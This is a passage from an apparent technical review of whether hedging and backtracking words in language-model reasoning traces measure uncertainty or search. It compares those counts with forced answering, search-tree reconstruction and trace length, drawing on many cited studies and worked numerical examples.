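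The number of reconsiderations in a trace can help identify whether it is uncertain, even if their positions don't help locate where the answer changes. This would happen if uncertain traces contained 45 reconsiderations per 1,000 steps and confident ones contained 20, scattered at random in both, and the answer changed once in each uncertain trace, at a random point. The evidence is fairly close to this picture, although R1's results on MMLU suggest some connection between when the model reconsiders and when its answer changes.

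One possible explanation is that markers depend on the model's confidence, which can change while the answer stays the same. Cheng and colleagues tested this by having the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 in a sentence added after each proposed answer. They used the difference in activations between high and low ratings as a steering vector for confidence. Adding this vector at the end of a proposal made the next token 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to be a backtracking word, and subtracting it made a backtracking word 36 to 42 points more likely.

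If a model's confidence in the same answer rises from 0.6 to 0.95 over several checks, "wait" may become less likely after each one, even though forced answering would show no switch. But the word's probability doesn't depend on confidence alone. Cheng and colleagues also calculated a vector from the difference between final and earlier proposals. This vector changed the probability of backtracking words about as much but had little effect on the confidence ratings. Across all proposals, the model's stated confidence also correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether it stopped.

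How useful doubt is seems to depend on when it occurs. When Cheng and colleagues raised confidence slightly from the first token, OLMo-3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. When they raised confidence only after the model had written 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 79.2 percent. This fits the finding that most of the reasoning that shapes the answer comes before the commitment boundary, though the difference between the two settings comes from a small set of problems.

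A model can also be right to doubt a step and still keep its answer, because the answer may not depend on that step. In the mathematics and science traces that Lee and colleagues labelled, 78.1 percent of the steps that a model later endorsed were correct, compared with 66.2 percent of those it was unsure about and 45.6 percent of those it rejected or doubted. But 79.6 percent of the wrong steps played no part in deriving the final answer.

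### Checks that find no error

When a check leaves the answer unchanged, the answer may have been correct, or the check may have missed an error. *First Try Matters* counts both outcomes as confirmatory. The labelling instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) class both as unsuccessful, along with checks that introduce a new error, so even a perfect check of a correct calculation counts as a failure.

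A check is useless if its result doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Testing for this requires measuring both the share of wrong answers the check catches and the share of correct answers it passes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured both for ten agents that work on the command line. On average, the agents' checks caught 61 percent of wrong solutions and passed 90 percent of correct ones.

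Suppose such an agent produces 100 solutions, of which 90 are correct. Its checks would pass about 81 correct solutions and 4 wrong ones. About 85 percent of the checks would be confirmatory, yet they would be informative, because 95 percent of the solutions that passed would be correct, compared with 90 percent before checking. A useless check that passed 85 percent of solutions at random would produce just as many confirmations, but only 90 percent of the solutions it passed would be correct. The share of confirmatory checks therefore doesn't show whether the checks are informative. An agent can also run programs to test its work, so the rates for checks inside a reasoning trace may be lower.

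Researchers can test a check inside a trace by giving it something to find. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, changed numbers in the steps before a check, left the check itself intact and forced an answer. In one of their examples the model followed the check and recovered the correct answer, while in another it ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer. They turned this idea into a score for any step:

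score = ½(|N| + |S|).

N is how much corrupting the step lowers the probability of the model's original final answer when the earlier steps are intact. S is the same drop when the earlier steps are also corrupted. Suppose corrupting a check lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are corrupted. Then N is 0.02, S is 0.50 and the score is 0.26. The check would seem almost useless if judged by N alone, although the model's answer depends heavily on it when the earlier steps contain errors.

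Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative." About 35 percent of the steps that the large open-weight model Kimi K2.6 wrote on MATH scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60 percent of those by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. These steps included some self-checks, but the largest group was intermediate calculations. Low scores are therefore not specific to reconsideration, since models also write many ordinary steps that barely affect their answers. The score applies most directly to checks that contain numbers, because a "wait" on its own has no numbers to corrupt.

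## How markers compare with direct measures of search

Forced answering detects search only when the search leads to a different answer. It misses cases where a model confirms its answer by a second method or drops an approach before reaching any answer. To find out whether more markers mean more alternatives tried, researchers have to identify the alternatives directly.

### What a direct measure counts

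Some researchers count distinct approaches by labelling the sentences in which a model tries an idea. Others rebuild the trace as a tree, where each step is a node, each alternative starts a branch, and backtracking is a return to an earlier node. Puzzles allow the strictest count, because researchers can list every possible state in advance. In a game of Countdown with four numbers, for example, the player combines one of six pairs of numbers, then one of three, then the last pair, choosing one of four operations each time. That gives (6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 paths.

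In the following invented example, the task is to make 16 from 2, 5 and 6. The first trace reads:

> Maybe 5 × 6 = 30, and 30 − 2 = 28. Too high. Wait, 2 × 6 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17. Too high. Alternatively, 2 × 5 = 10, and 10 + 6 = 16. Done.

The second trace reads:

> Maybe 2 × 5 = 10, and 10 + 6 = 16. That works. Wait, 2 × 5 = 10, and 10 + 6 = 16. Still right. Alternatively, 5 × 2 = 10, and 6 + 10 = 16. Done.

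The two traces have very different search trees but the same marker density. Both contain "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively", and both are 52 tokens long if every word, number, sign and punctuation mark counts as a token, so each has about 58 markers per 1,000 tokens.

| Measure | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 3 | 3 |
| Different first moves | 3 | 1 |
| Different states reached | 6 | 2 |
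| Wrong results reached | 2 | 0 |

### Labelling the function of each sentence

In the 1980s the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld studied recordings of students thinking aloud and divided their work into episodes such as reading, planning and exploring. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied his scheme to DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. Human annotators gave each of 3,087 sentences one of seven labels. Three of these labels cover behaviour that a marker count adds together:

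- **Explore:** the model suggests an idea or makes a guess, as in "Maybe we can try substituting different values for x".
- **Verify:** the model judges whether something is correct, as in "Let me double-check my calculations".
- **Monitor:** the model hesitates or takes stock between episodes, as in "But wait, hold on".

Under this scheme, only a sentence with a new idea is labeled exploration, so a bare "wait" doesn't count, though it may come just before such a sentence.

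*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 15 models and 100 problems from Omni-MATH. GPT-5 labelled 410,991 sentences, after its labels matched those of human annotators on 86 percent of a test set. "Maybe" and "suspect" were typical of exploration. The seven reasoning models with open traces used 9 to 14 percent of their tokens for exploration, compared with 0.2 to 2.6 percent for standard models. Between these two classes of model, then, more markers probably do go with more exploration.

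Within one model, the balance between exploring and verifying depends on the problem. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode spent 11.6 percent of its tokens on exploring and 10.5 percent on verifying. On 50 school word problems from GSM8K, it spent 3.5 percent on exploring and 55.9 percent on verifying. The same marker density could therefore reflect search on Omni-MATH and mostly checking on GSM8K.

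Li, Fan and colleagues also examined what models do after exploring. They fitted a regression to 500 traces from five models, predicting whether the answer was correct from each episode type's share of the trace and the frequency of each transition between episodes. A larger share of exploration lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer (weight −0.54), as did more frequent transitions from exploring straight to verifying (−0.45) or to the answer (−0.41). More frequent transitions from exploring to monitoring (+0.41) or to analysis (+0.31) raised it. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that models in successful traces think an idea through before they test it.

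The regression did not include problem difficulty. Hard problems may cause both more exploration and more wrong answers, which would explain the negative weight on exploration even if exploration does no harm. Still, the transitions point to a property that a marker count misses, because two traces can contain the same number of guesses but differ in what the model does with them.

### What models do after "wait"

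Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, come closest to testing whether a marker introduces an alternative. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models and used a program to group common sentence openings by meaning, without a list of markers. One of the seven groups contains openings such as "wait" and "wait no", and another contains openings such as "alternatively perhaps" and "so perhaps". They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge what the reasoning model did at a sample of these openings in traces on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

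| What the model did | "Wait" group (1,294 cases) | "Alternatively" group (192 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecked one calculation, fact or claim | 85.4% | 80.2% |
| Reopened a specific case | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Abandoned its strategy or proposed a new one | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The "wait" and "alternatively" groups hardly differ here as signs of a new approach, although "alternatively" might seem a much better one. The 1.6 percent figure underestimates search because a model can try another candidate without changing its strategy, as happens in the first invented trace with the move from 5 × 6 to 2 × 6. If every reopened case counts as search, the share rises to 14.4 percent for the "wait" group and 19.8 percent for the "alternatively" group.

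A high count of markers could be weak evidence of search even if most markers don't introduce a new strategy. Suppose each "wait" has a 1.6 percent chance of introducing one, independently of the others. A trace with 20 "waits" then has a 28 percent chance of containing at least one change of strategy, and a trace with 40 has a 48 percent chance. The higher count makes a change more likely, but a reader who inferred one from 40 "waits" would be wrong about half the time.

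Lee, Queen and Zou also tested how well different measures separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the number of "waits" scored 0.60, and a small model given the sequence of sentence groups scored 0.70. The order of the groups therefore seems to carry information that the count lacks. But the attempts at each problem came from different models, and similar features, together with the wording, identified the model almost perfectly. Part of the higher score may come from recognising which model wrote the trace, since some models are better than others.

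### Rebuilding the tree

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn traces from ten reasoning models into graphs. Claude marked each step as successful or failed, where a failed step is one that the model abandons, whether or not it contains an error. The failed-step fraction is

FSF = failed steps / all steps.

If each state is a step, the first invented trace has an FSF of 4/6, or about 0.67, and the second has an FSF of zero.

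Responses with a lower FSF were more often correct than other responses to the same question, for all ten models in both mathematics and science. Feng and colleagues also measured the share of text in which a model rechecks or restates earlier material, which is closer to what marker counts measure. That share predicted correctness less consistently, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mathematics, a higher share went with more correct answers.

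FSF measures how much of the reasoning was unsuccessful search, so it depends on the model's ability as well as its habits. A model that happens to choose the right approach first has nothing to abandon and scores zero, and a model that solves a problem in three different ways can also score zero. A low FSF therefore doesn't mean that a model should search less.

Abandoned attempts may also reduce accuracy after the model has moved on from them. Feng and colleagues took traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut them off after a failed branch, and had the model continue eight times with the branch and eight times without it. Deleting the last failed branch raised R1's accuracy from 9.7 to 23.8 percent and GPT-OSS 120B's from 16.5 to 27.3 percent. Replacing R1's branch with a short summary resulted in 22.6 percent accuracy, so R1 could keep a record of the failed attempt with little loss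 of accuracy.

These gains probably overstate the usual harm because Feng and colleagues edited only traces with wrong answers, which leaves out many cases where a model abandoned an attempt and then recovered. Even so, the experiment gives a reason why more search within a trace need not improve the answer: failed attempts remain in the model's input as it generates the rest of the trace.

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) also rebuilds traces as trees, and marks exploration, backtracking and verification in them. A neural network given these trees predicted correctness more accurately, by 3.9 to 8.3 percent on average, depending on which model generated the traces.

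Measures that use judge models aren't fully independent of marker words. Feng and colleagues split traces at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", then had a model label the pieces as progress or review. The judge's instructions in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) define backtracking as abandoning or correcting an idea and adopting a new one, but they also list "but", "wait" and "another" as cues.

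### Search in board games

Board games make it easier to check a search tree rebuilt from a trace, because a move is either on the board or not. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses Go problems in which the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. The study turned each trace into a tree of candidate moves, expected replies and assessments of the outcomes. Experts agreed with 93 to 98 percent of the extraction.

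On easy problems without suggested moves, the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 wrote about 31,100 tokens per problem, but its search trees contained only about 25 nodes, counting both moves and verdicts. At 14 markers per 1,000 tokens, a realistic density for mathematics, a trace of that length would contain about 435 markers, or 17 per node, so most of the markers could not introduce a new move.

Bai and colleagues score the quality of the search with

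SearchE = 100 × [0.5(1 − W) + 0.3F + 0.2(1 − R)],

where W is the share of effort wasted on wrong first moves, F is a measure of whether the model starts with the correct move, and R reflects how late it considers that move. If a model wastes 60 percent of its effort, starts with a wrong move and has an R of 0.5, it scores 30. On the easy problems, Kimi-K2.5 scored 39.9 when it could choose from four moves and 26.4 when it had to find its own. Stronger models did better by considering the correct move earlier and spending more effort on it, and longer traces didn't necessarily contain better search.

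The amount of backtracking depends on the definition even in this setting. Bai and colleagues count it only when a model returns to a first move it has already considered. In the first invented trace, the model returns to the starting numbers twice but tries a new first move each time, so by their definition the trace contains no backtracking.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates breadth, the number of first moves a model considers, from depth, the number of moves it looks ahead. In the study, 27 models played four-in-a-row against each other on a 4-by-9 board, and GPT-5 extracted search trees from the 14 models with complete traces. Models with larger trees won more often. In a regression on both breadth and depth, only breadth predicted the win rate. This supports the idea that trying more alternatives helps,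 at least in this game, but it comes from only 14 models.

Much of the deeper search seems to have had no effect on play. Chen and colleagues compared two formulas for predicting a model's move, one based on the whole tree and the other based only on the position right after each candidate move. On turns where only one formula was right, the whole-tree formula was right 512 times and the other 1,236 times. A tree therefore shows which alternatives a model wrote down, but researchers need a further test to find out whether the model used them.

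### Markers without search, and search without markers

Rumination, R1's repeated return to reasoning it has already examined, produces many markers without any new alternatives. The study that coined the term measured rumination by the share of five-word sequences that recur within a trace, and found that this share rises with the difficulty of mathematics problems. Repetition is an imperfect measure of rumination, since a model that tests many candidates may describe each one in the same words. For example, the first invented trace repeats "too high" although it contains real search.

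In R1's trace about the eight people at a round table, the same markers introduce new answers, repetition and dead ends. In the thirteenth cycle, a "wait" leads R1 back to 240, which it had already calculated, and in the eighteenth, an "alternatively" introduces a formula that it drops at once. A marker count treats all these uses equally.

Search can also happen without leaving any words in the trace. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers many times before it writes a token. The model was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read a valid set of answer probabilities after each one. When asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish", then switched to "echinoderm" before writing anything.

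Cui and Ye count a reversal when one option leads for at least three passes in a row, another later leads for at least three, and the model ends on that second option. On 260 four-option questions, 32 percent of instances were reversals. The model ended on the correct answer in 52 percent of reversals, and accuracy was 34 percent higher than in the other instances. This is probably a relative difference, which would put accuracy in the other instances at about 39 percent, because a difference of 34 percentage points would put it at 18 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

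The higher accuracy doesn't prove that reversing helped, because the model may have reversed on different questions from those it answered directly. But in 72 percent of reversals, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that it was correcting a superficial first guess. A marker count would be zero throughout, so Huginn shows that a language model can search without words. It doesn't show how often ordinary reasoning models do this, because it is built differently from the models in marker studies.

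### One long trace or several short ones

A model can also search by producing several separate attempts. With a fixed amount of computing power, backtracking leaves room for fewer attempts because it makes each trace longer. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two strategies on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles, using small models they trained from scratch.

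One study trained some models on records of depth-first search, which follows a path to its end and then returns to the latest point with an untried alternative. These models learned to backtrack within a trace. The study trained other models only on correct solutions, sampled many attempts from each, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct. With equal computing power, separate attempts did better on Countdown and backtracking did better on Sudoku.

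In Countdown, the backtracking model learned from a search program that solved only 57 percent of the training puzzles, and it copied the program's way of searching, including many of its wrong turns. Qin and colleagues measured this by counting the wrong end states each model reached before a solution. The model trained only on solutions typically needed fewer than ten attempts on the puzzles it solved, far fewer than the number of wrong turns the search program took. It looked worse by a count of visible search because it wrote down no backtracking.

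Another version learned from search records that omitted one intermediate step, and it performed about as well as the model trained only on solutions. It must have worked out part of the search internally. This is evidence from an ordinary, though very small, transformer that a model can do the same search while writing out less of it.

Qin and colleagues link the opposite result on Sudoku to the depth of its search tree. Depth could matter because the chance of at least one error grows with each step. If a model gets each step right with a probability of 0.95, it completes a three-step solution without error 86 percent of the time, but a 60-step solution only 4.6 percent of the time, so it would need about 22 separate attempts on average to complete the longer one. If it instead detects every error immediately and repeats only that step, it needs about 63 steps in total. The advantage of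 backtracking shrinks if the model detects errors late or returns to the wrong place.

A long trace also takes more computation than several short ones of the same total length, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Attention computation grows with the square of the length, so one trace of 4,096 tokens needs about four times as much as four traces of 1,024. However, separate attempts require a way to choose among the results. A program can easily check a Countdown or Sudoku solution, but many other tasks have no such check.

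Reinforcement learning changed how the two Countdown models compared. The backtracking model, which had copied the search program, developed its own search patterns and solved nearly 70 percent of the test puzzles. The model trained only on solutions became much better at its first attempt but gained little from further ones, because its attempts had become too similar to one another.

Researchers call this loss of variety "coverage shrinkage", in which accuracy on a single sample rises while pass@k falls for larger k. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trace it to points in the training data where several continuations would be valid but the example follows one without explaining why. They had models work through a branching graph of calculations to find the value of a variable. When the training solutions started at the root, which required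 choosing a branch, pass@k for larger k first rose and then fell. When the solutions started from the target, which required no such choice, pass@k stayed almost perfect.

The choice of opening word may similarly determine how many markers a trace contains. Nguyen and colleagues found that models distilled from R1 tended to backtrack at length if the trace began with "Okay" or "Alright", while other openings such as "To" could lead to short, direct reasoning. Forcing the backtracking style raised accuracy by up to 60 percent on arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, but the direct style did better on questions about capital cities. A model that begins every trace with "Okay" might therefore produce many markers in every sample while trying the same approach each time.

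Nguyen and colleagues recovered part of the lost coverage in two other small models by sampling the first word evenly from the eight most likely candidates and then letting the model continue as usual. Late in training, this clearly raised pass@k for larger k, so the models could still produce the alternative approaches. Neither a marker count nor a search tree from one trace would have revealed these approaches.

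### Confidence and the alternatives in a trace

A single trace can still provide some of the information that separate samples give. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) put 270 questions to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had it state its confidence in each answer. They compared its stated confidence with semantic entropy, which they calculated by sampling ten answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how evenly the answers were spread across the groups.

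When the model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence barely separated correct from incorrect answers, scoring 0.56 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the score rose to 0.80. On factual questions, the score kept rising with longer reasoning, even though the answers didn't become more accurate. When both methods used about 200 tokens per question, stated confidence scored 0.84 on these questions and semantic entropy scored 0.89.

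Podolak and Verma suggest that a model's stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has raised in its trace. To test this, they gave the traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to predict the answer and how certain it was. At about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.84 and the original model scored 0.85, and their confidence scores had a correlation of 0.57. So the text contained nearly all the useful information about confidence.

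They go further and conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty. That doesn't follow, because a model may be unable to report a state that still affects what it writes. Cheng and colleagues found that steering with a confidence vector changed the probability of backtracking words, which suggests that such a state exists.

The reader, GPT-4o-mini, saw both the hedges and the alternatives, and could have used either signal. A trace can express doubt between Paris and Lyon by naming both cities, by repeating "maybe", or both. Giving the reader one version of each trace without the markers and another without the rejected alternatives would separate the two signals. If its score fell only when the alternatives were missing, a count of distinct candidates would be a better measure of the reasoning model's uncertainty than a count of markers.

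## Markers and response length

A raw marker count rises with the length of a trace even if the rate of marker use stays the same. At 14 markers per 1,000 tokens, a trace of 2,000 tokens contains 28 markers and one of 12,000 contains 168. The longer trace may contain more search, or only more detailed algebra. Dividing the count by length does not fully correct for this, because the markers themselves often affect length.

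### What density leaves uncorrected

After writing "wait", a model usually goes on to recheck something, which makes the trace longer. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 tokens to solve without any doubt, and each marker adds 60 tokens of checking. With m markers, the density per 1,000 tokens is

D = 1,000m / (1,000 + 60m).

Ten markers give a density of 6.3, 100 give 14.3 and 200 give 15.4. Doubling the markers from 100 to 200 raises the density by only 8 percent, and no number of markers can raise it above 16.7. Among long traces, density therefore rises very little with additional checking.

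If a model writes the same passage five times, the number of markers grows fivefold but their density stays the same. Using density therefore keeps loops from inflating the measure, but it does not distinguish a looping trace from one in which the model raises new doubts at the same rate.

Irrelevant text lowers the density of markers without changing their count. *U-Space* (2026) describes a way to test any confidence score for sensitivity to such text. The researchers obtain an answer without reasoning, then insert longer and longer sequences of counting before the same answer. The question and answer stay fixed, so any steady change in the score comes from the padding. Adding 1,000 tokens of counting to a 1,000-token trace with 14 markers would leave the marker count at 14 but lower the density from 14 to 7 per 1,000 tokens.

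Token limits affect both the count and the density of markers. At 14 markers per 1,000 tokens, a 12,000-token trace would contain 168 markers, but only 57 if a limit cut it off at 4,096 tokens. The density is unchanged only if the markers are evenly spread. A finished response usually ends with a write-up that contains few markers, so an unfinished one can have a higher density because it lacks that ending.

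### Supplying the solution

In their self-distillation study, Kim and colleagues changed both the number of markers and the length of responses by giving a model more or less help. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in 12.5 to 50 percent of its attempts. The model answered them under four conditions, seeing each problem alone, with the final write-up of a correct response, with a response it had written earlier while seeing the full solution, or with the full solution including its reasoning trace. The last column of the table gives the average marker count divided by the average response length.

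| Supplied with the problem | Correct | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Earlier guided response | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The marker count falls about 21-fold from the first row to the last, with a factor of seven due to shorter responses and a factor of three due to lower marker density. Kim and colleagues conclude that richer information makes the model more concise and more confident. The fall in density gives this some support, because density would have stayed at 14 if the responses had become shorter without changing in style.

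But a model that can copy a solution also has less to write, because it doesn't need to look for an approach and can condense the supplied reasoning, leaving out the wrong turns. The second row suggests that this matters more than knowing the answer. A final write-up normally states the answer, yet the model wrote almost as many markers when given a write-up as it did without help. It seems to have worked through the problem again, and it still got 22 percent of its answers wrong.

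The write-up also affects the density. It made up about 640 of the 13,054 tokens in an unguided response. If the responses in the last row ended with a write-up of the same length, and write-ups contain no markers, the densities within the traces are 14.7 and 7.1, a twofold difference instead of a threefold one.

A simple formula describes the averages quite well:

tokens ≈ 1,300 + 64 × markers.

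The line runs through the first and last rows, and its predictions for the other two are within 4 percent of the actual lengths. If the line holds, every response contains about 1,300 tokens of plain solution, plus 64 tokens for each marker. Marker density would then fall because the plain solution takes up a larger share of a shorter response, while density outside it stays about the same in all four conditions. Four averages from one model can't establish this, but they show that a threefold fall in density need not mean that the model expresses doubt less often while exploring.

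Instructions about style also affect marker density. Kim and colleagues gave the model the full solution again and asked it for a detailed trace with as much uncertainty or ambiguity as possible. The model wrote 31.4 markers in 3,098 tokens, or 10.1 per 1,000, more than twice its density with the same solution and the ordinary prompt.

Average token entropy fell from 0.385 when the model had no help to 0.218 when the prompt included the full solution. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of lower uncertainty inside the model. But copying the solution would also lower entropy, because text already in the prompt is easy to predict.

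### Trace length as a confidence signal

If the number of markers mostly rises with trace length, length alone may indicate uncertainty just as well. Devic and colleagues tested this by treating a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence. They ran six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, on ten datasets of mostly multiple-choice or short factual questions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

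When the prompt also asked for confidence in words, length scored between 0.68 and 0.76 on average for the four larger models. It scored 0.57 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. The reasoning models' stated confidence did slightly worse than length, at 0.66 to 0.71. Across all three prompts, adding the two signals together gave the best score in 110 of 120 cases for the larger models. The results varied widely between datasets. For OpenThinker2-32B, length scored 0.85 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 0.60 on the much harder graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA.

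Averages over many questions can hide how little can be inferred from the length of a single trace. *U-Space* found that the lengths of correct and incorrect responses overlap substantially. On TriviaQA, some of the variation came from some models usually writing more than others.

Difficulty could explain the link between length and errors, since harder problems take more steps and produce more errors. Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o, and found that length still predicted errors better than guessing within each group. This only partly controls for difficulty, because problems with the same rating can still differ in difficulty.

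*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) used the stricter method of comparing attempts at the same question. It found that length mattered mainly on questions the model could sometimes solve. Accuracy on these was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct attempts, and lower for much shorter or much longer attempts. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy questions and low at any length on the hardest. A short trace is therefore not always a good sign, and neither is a low marker count that only reflects a short trace.

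Reinforcement learning can also create a link between length and error. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, divides each response's contribution to training by its length, so a long wrong response receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version without this division. The score for length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the division isn't necessary for the increase. However, increases this small don't explain the much higher scores of the larger models.

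Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that reasoning training makes length informative. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so Althoubi could compare both modes in the same model. On open-ended mathematics, length predicted correctness equally well in both modes, and the study's best prediction from length came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi reproduced Devic and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions and attributes the disagreement to the answer format. This is plausible because a model can answer a multiple-choice question in a few words but usually has to write out the steps of a mathematics problem in either mode.

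The 4,096-token limit in Devic and colleagues' main experiments may also have contributed to their results. A response that reaches the limit has the maximum length and may contain no answer. If the grading counts such responses as wrong, the limit strengthens the link between length and error.

### Counting words instead of tokens

Devic and colleagues consider forking tokens a key reason why trace length is predictive. For each dataset, they took the 50 words with the highest average entropy and counted them in every trace. The table gives average AUROC over the ten datasets.

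| Score | OpenThinker2-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.728 | 0.693 | 0.595 |
| Forking-token count | 0.738 | 0.699 | 0.586 |
| Both combined | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.606 |
| Best single forking token | 0.724 | 0.702 | 0.579 |

For the two reasoning models, the count does slightly better than length, and combining them improves on the count by at most 0.003. The rank correlation between the two is typically well above 0.8. Forking tokens may be what makes length informative, as Devic and colleagues argue, but the count may also work because it is a good estimate of length. They found that the score improves as they add words to the set, until it matches the score for length, but this would also happen if each added word only made the estimate of length more accurate. It would help to separate the explanations by counting 50 common words with low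 entropy, which should do worse if indecision is what matters.

Results for single words look more favourable to markers. "Maybe" was the best forking token for OpenThinker2-32B on seven of the ten datasets, and counting it alone worked about as well as measuring length. But Devic and colleagues chose the best word separately for each dataset after seeing the results, so the scores in the last row are somewhat too high.

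They also tested a fixed list of six words: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". With the prompt that asked for confidence in words, this count came within 0.02 of length for all four larger models. But the list is a poor test of epistemic markers because "or" is an ordinary conjunction, and the search pattern printed in the paper also matches words that end in "or", including "for". Since "for" is so common, the count may follow length more closely than it follows doubt.

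### What markers add once length is known

When Devic and colleagues added the forking-token count to length as a predictor of errors, the average score rose by only about 0.01 for each of the two reasoning models. This is an indirect test of epistemic markers, because many forking tokens aren't markers. A more direct test is to compare how often markers occur in correct and failed traces after adjusting for length.

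Adjusting for length can understate the connection between doubt and errors. If doubt makes a model write more, the adjustment also removes part of the effect of doubt.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found a case where markers did add information beyond length. Wang analysed traces from open-weight reasoning models on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles that people had also attempted. Failed traces were on average about 2.2 times as long as successful ones. After adjusting for length, puzzle and model, they also contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters, or about 1.7 more per 1,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle.

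On Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems, failed traces differed from successful ones at equal length mainly in repetition. Their rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher, without a clear increase in hedging. This result is less certain because each model made only five to eight errors on the task. Still, it fits the limits of marker density, since a model can fail by repeating itself without hedging more often per 1,000 tokens.

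Wang's results suggest that markers can carry information beyond length, but perhaps only on some tasks.

### Comparing runs at the same length

A shorter trace may mean that the model reasoned better or only that it stopped sooner. To separate these possibilities, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, run the same question under two conditions and compare the answers at the same number of tokens. If a run is unfinished at that point, they force the model to answer. They then sort the pairs by which runs had finished. A difference between two unfinished runs can't come from stopping sooner, so it reflects what the model had written so far.

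Carlon and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, eight times under each condition. One condition added an instruction to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly. At 512 tokens, the instruction raised accuracy from 59.8 to 62.9 percent. For this comparison, they removed the instruction before reading off the answers, so it could affect them only through the reasoning text.

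| State at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Difference in accuracy (points) | Contribution to the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run finished | 61.9% | +2.7 | +1.7 |
| Only the concise run finished | 17.8% | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7% | −6.0 | −0.1 |
| Both runs finished | 18.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Each contribution is the share times the difference, so the first row gives 0.619 × 2.7 ≈ 1.7 points. More than half of the gain came from pairs in which neither run had finished. The instruction therefore improved the early reasoning and also made the model stop sooner. The pairs in the first row probably involve harder questions than average, so the 2.7 points may not apply to the rest. At 2,048 tokens, the total gain was only 1.0 point and could have been due to chance. A different prompt, which announced a token limit, shortened typical traces by 12 to 17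 percent but produced no consistent gain at the same number of tokens.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. At 512 tokens, lower effort was 2.8 to 19.0 points more accurate than high effort, depending on the model, test and setting, mostly because lower-effort runs stopped sooner. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points of this gap. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed −1.0 to +3.2 points, and none of the differences within them was clearly above zero. High effort could still be more accurate if the model was free to finish.

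Counting markers over whole traces would mix these effects together, because low-effort traces are shorter and have less room for markers. Carlon and colleagues avoided most of this problem by counting phrases only in the first 256 tokens of each trace. In gpt-oss-20b, phrases that introduce an alternative strategy became more frequent as effort increased, while backtracking phrases showed no steady trend.

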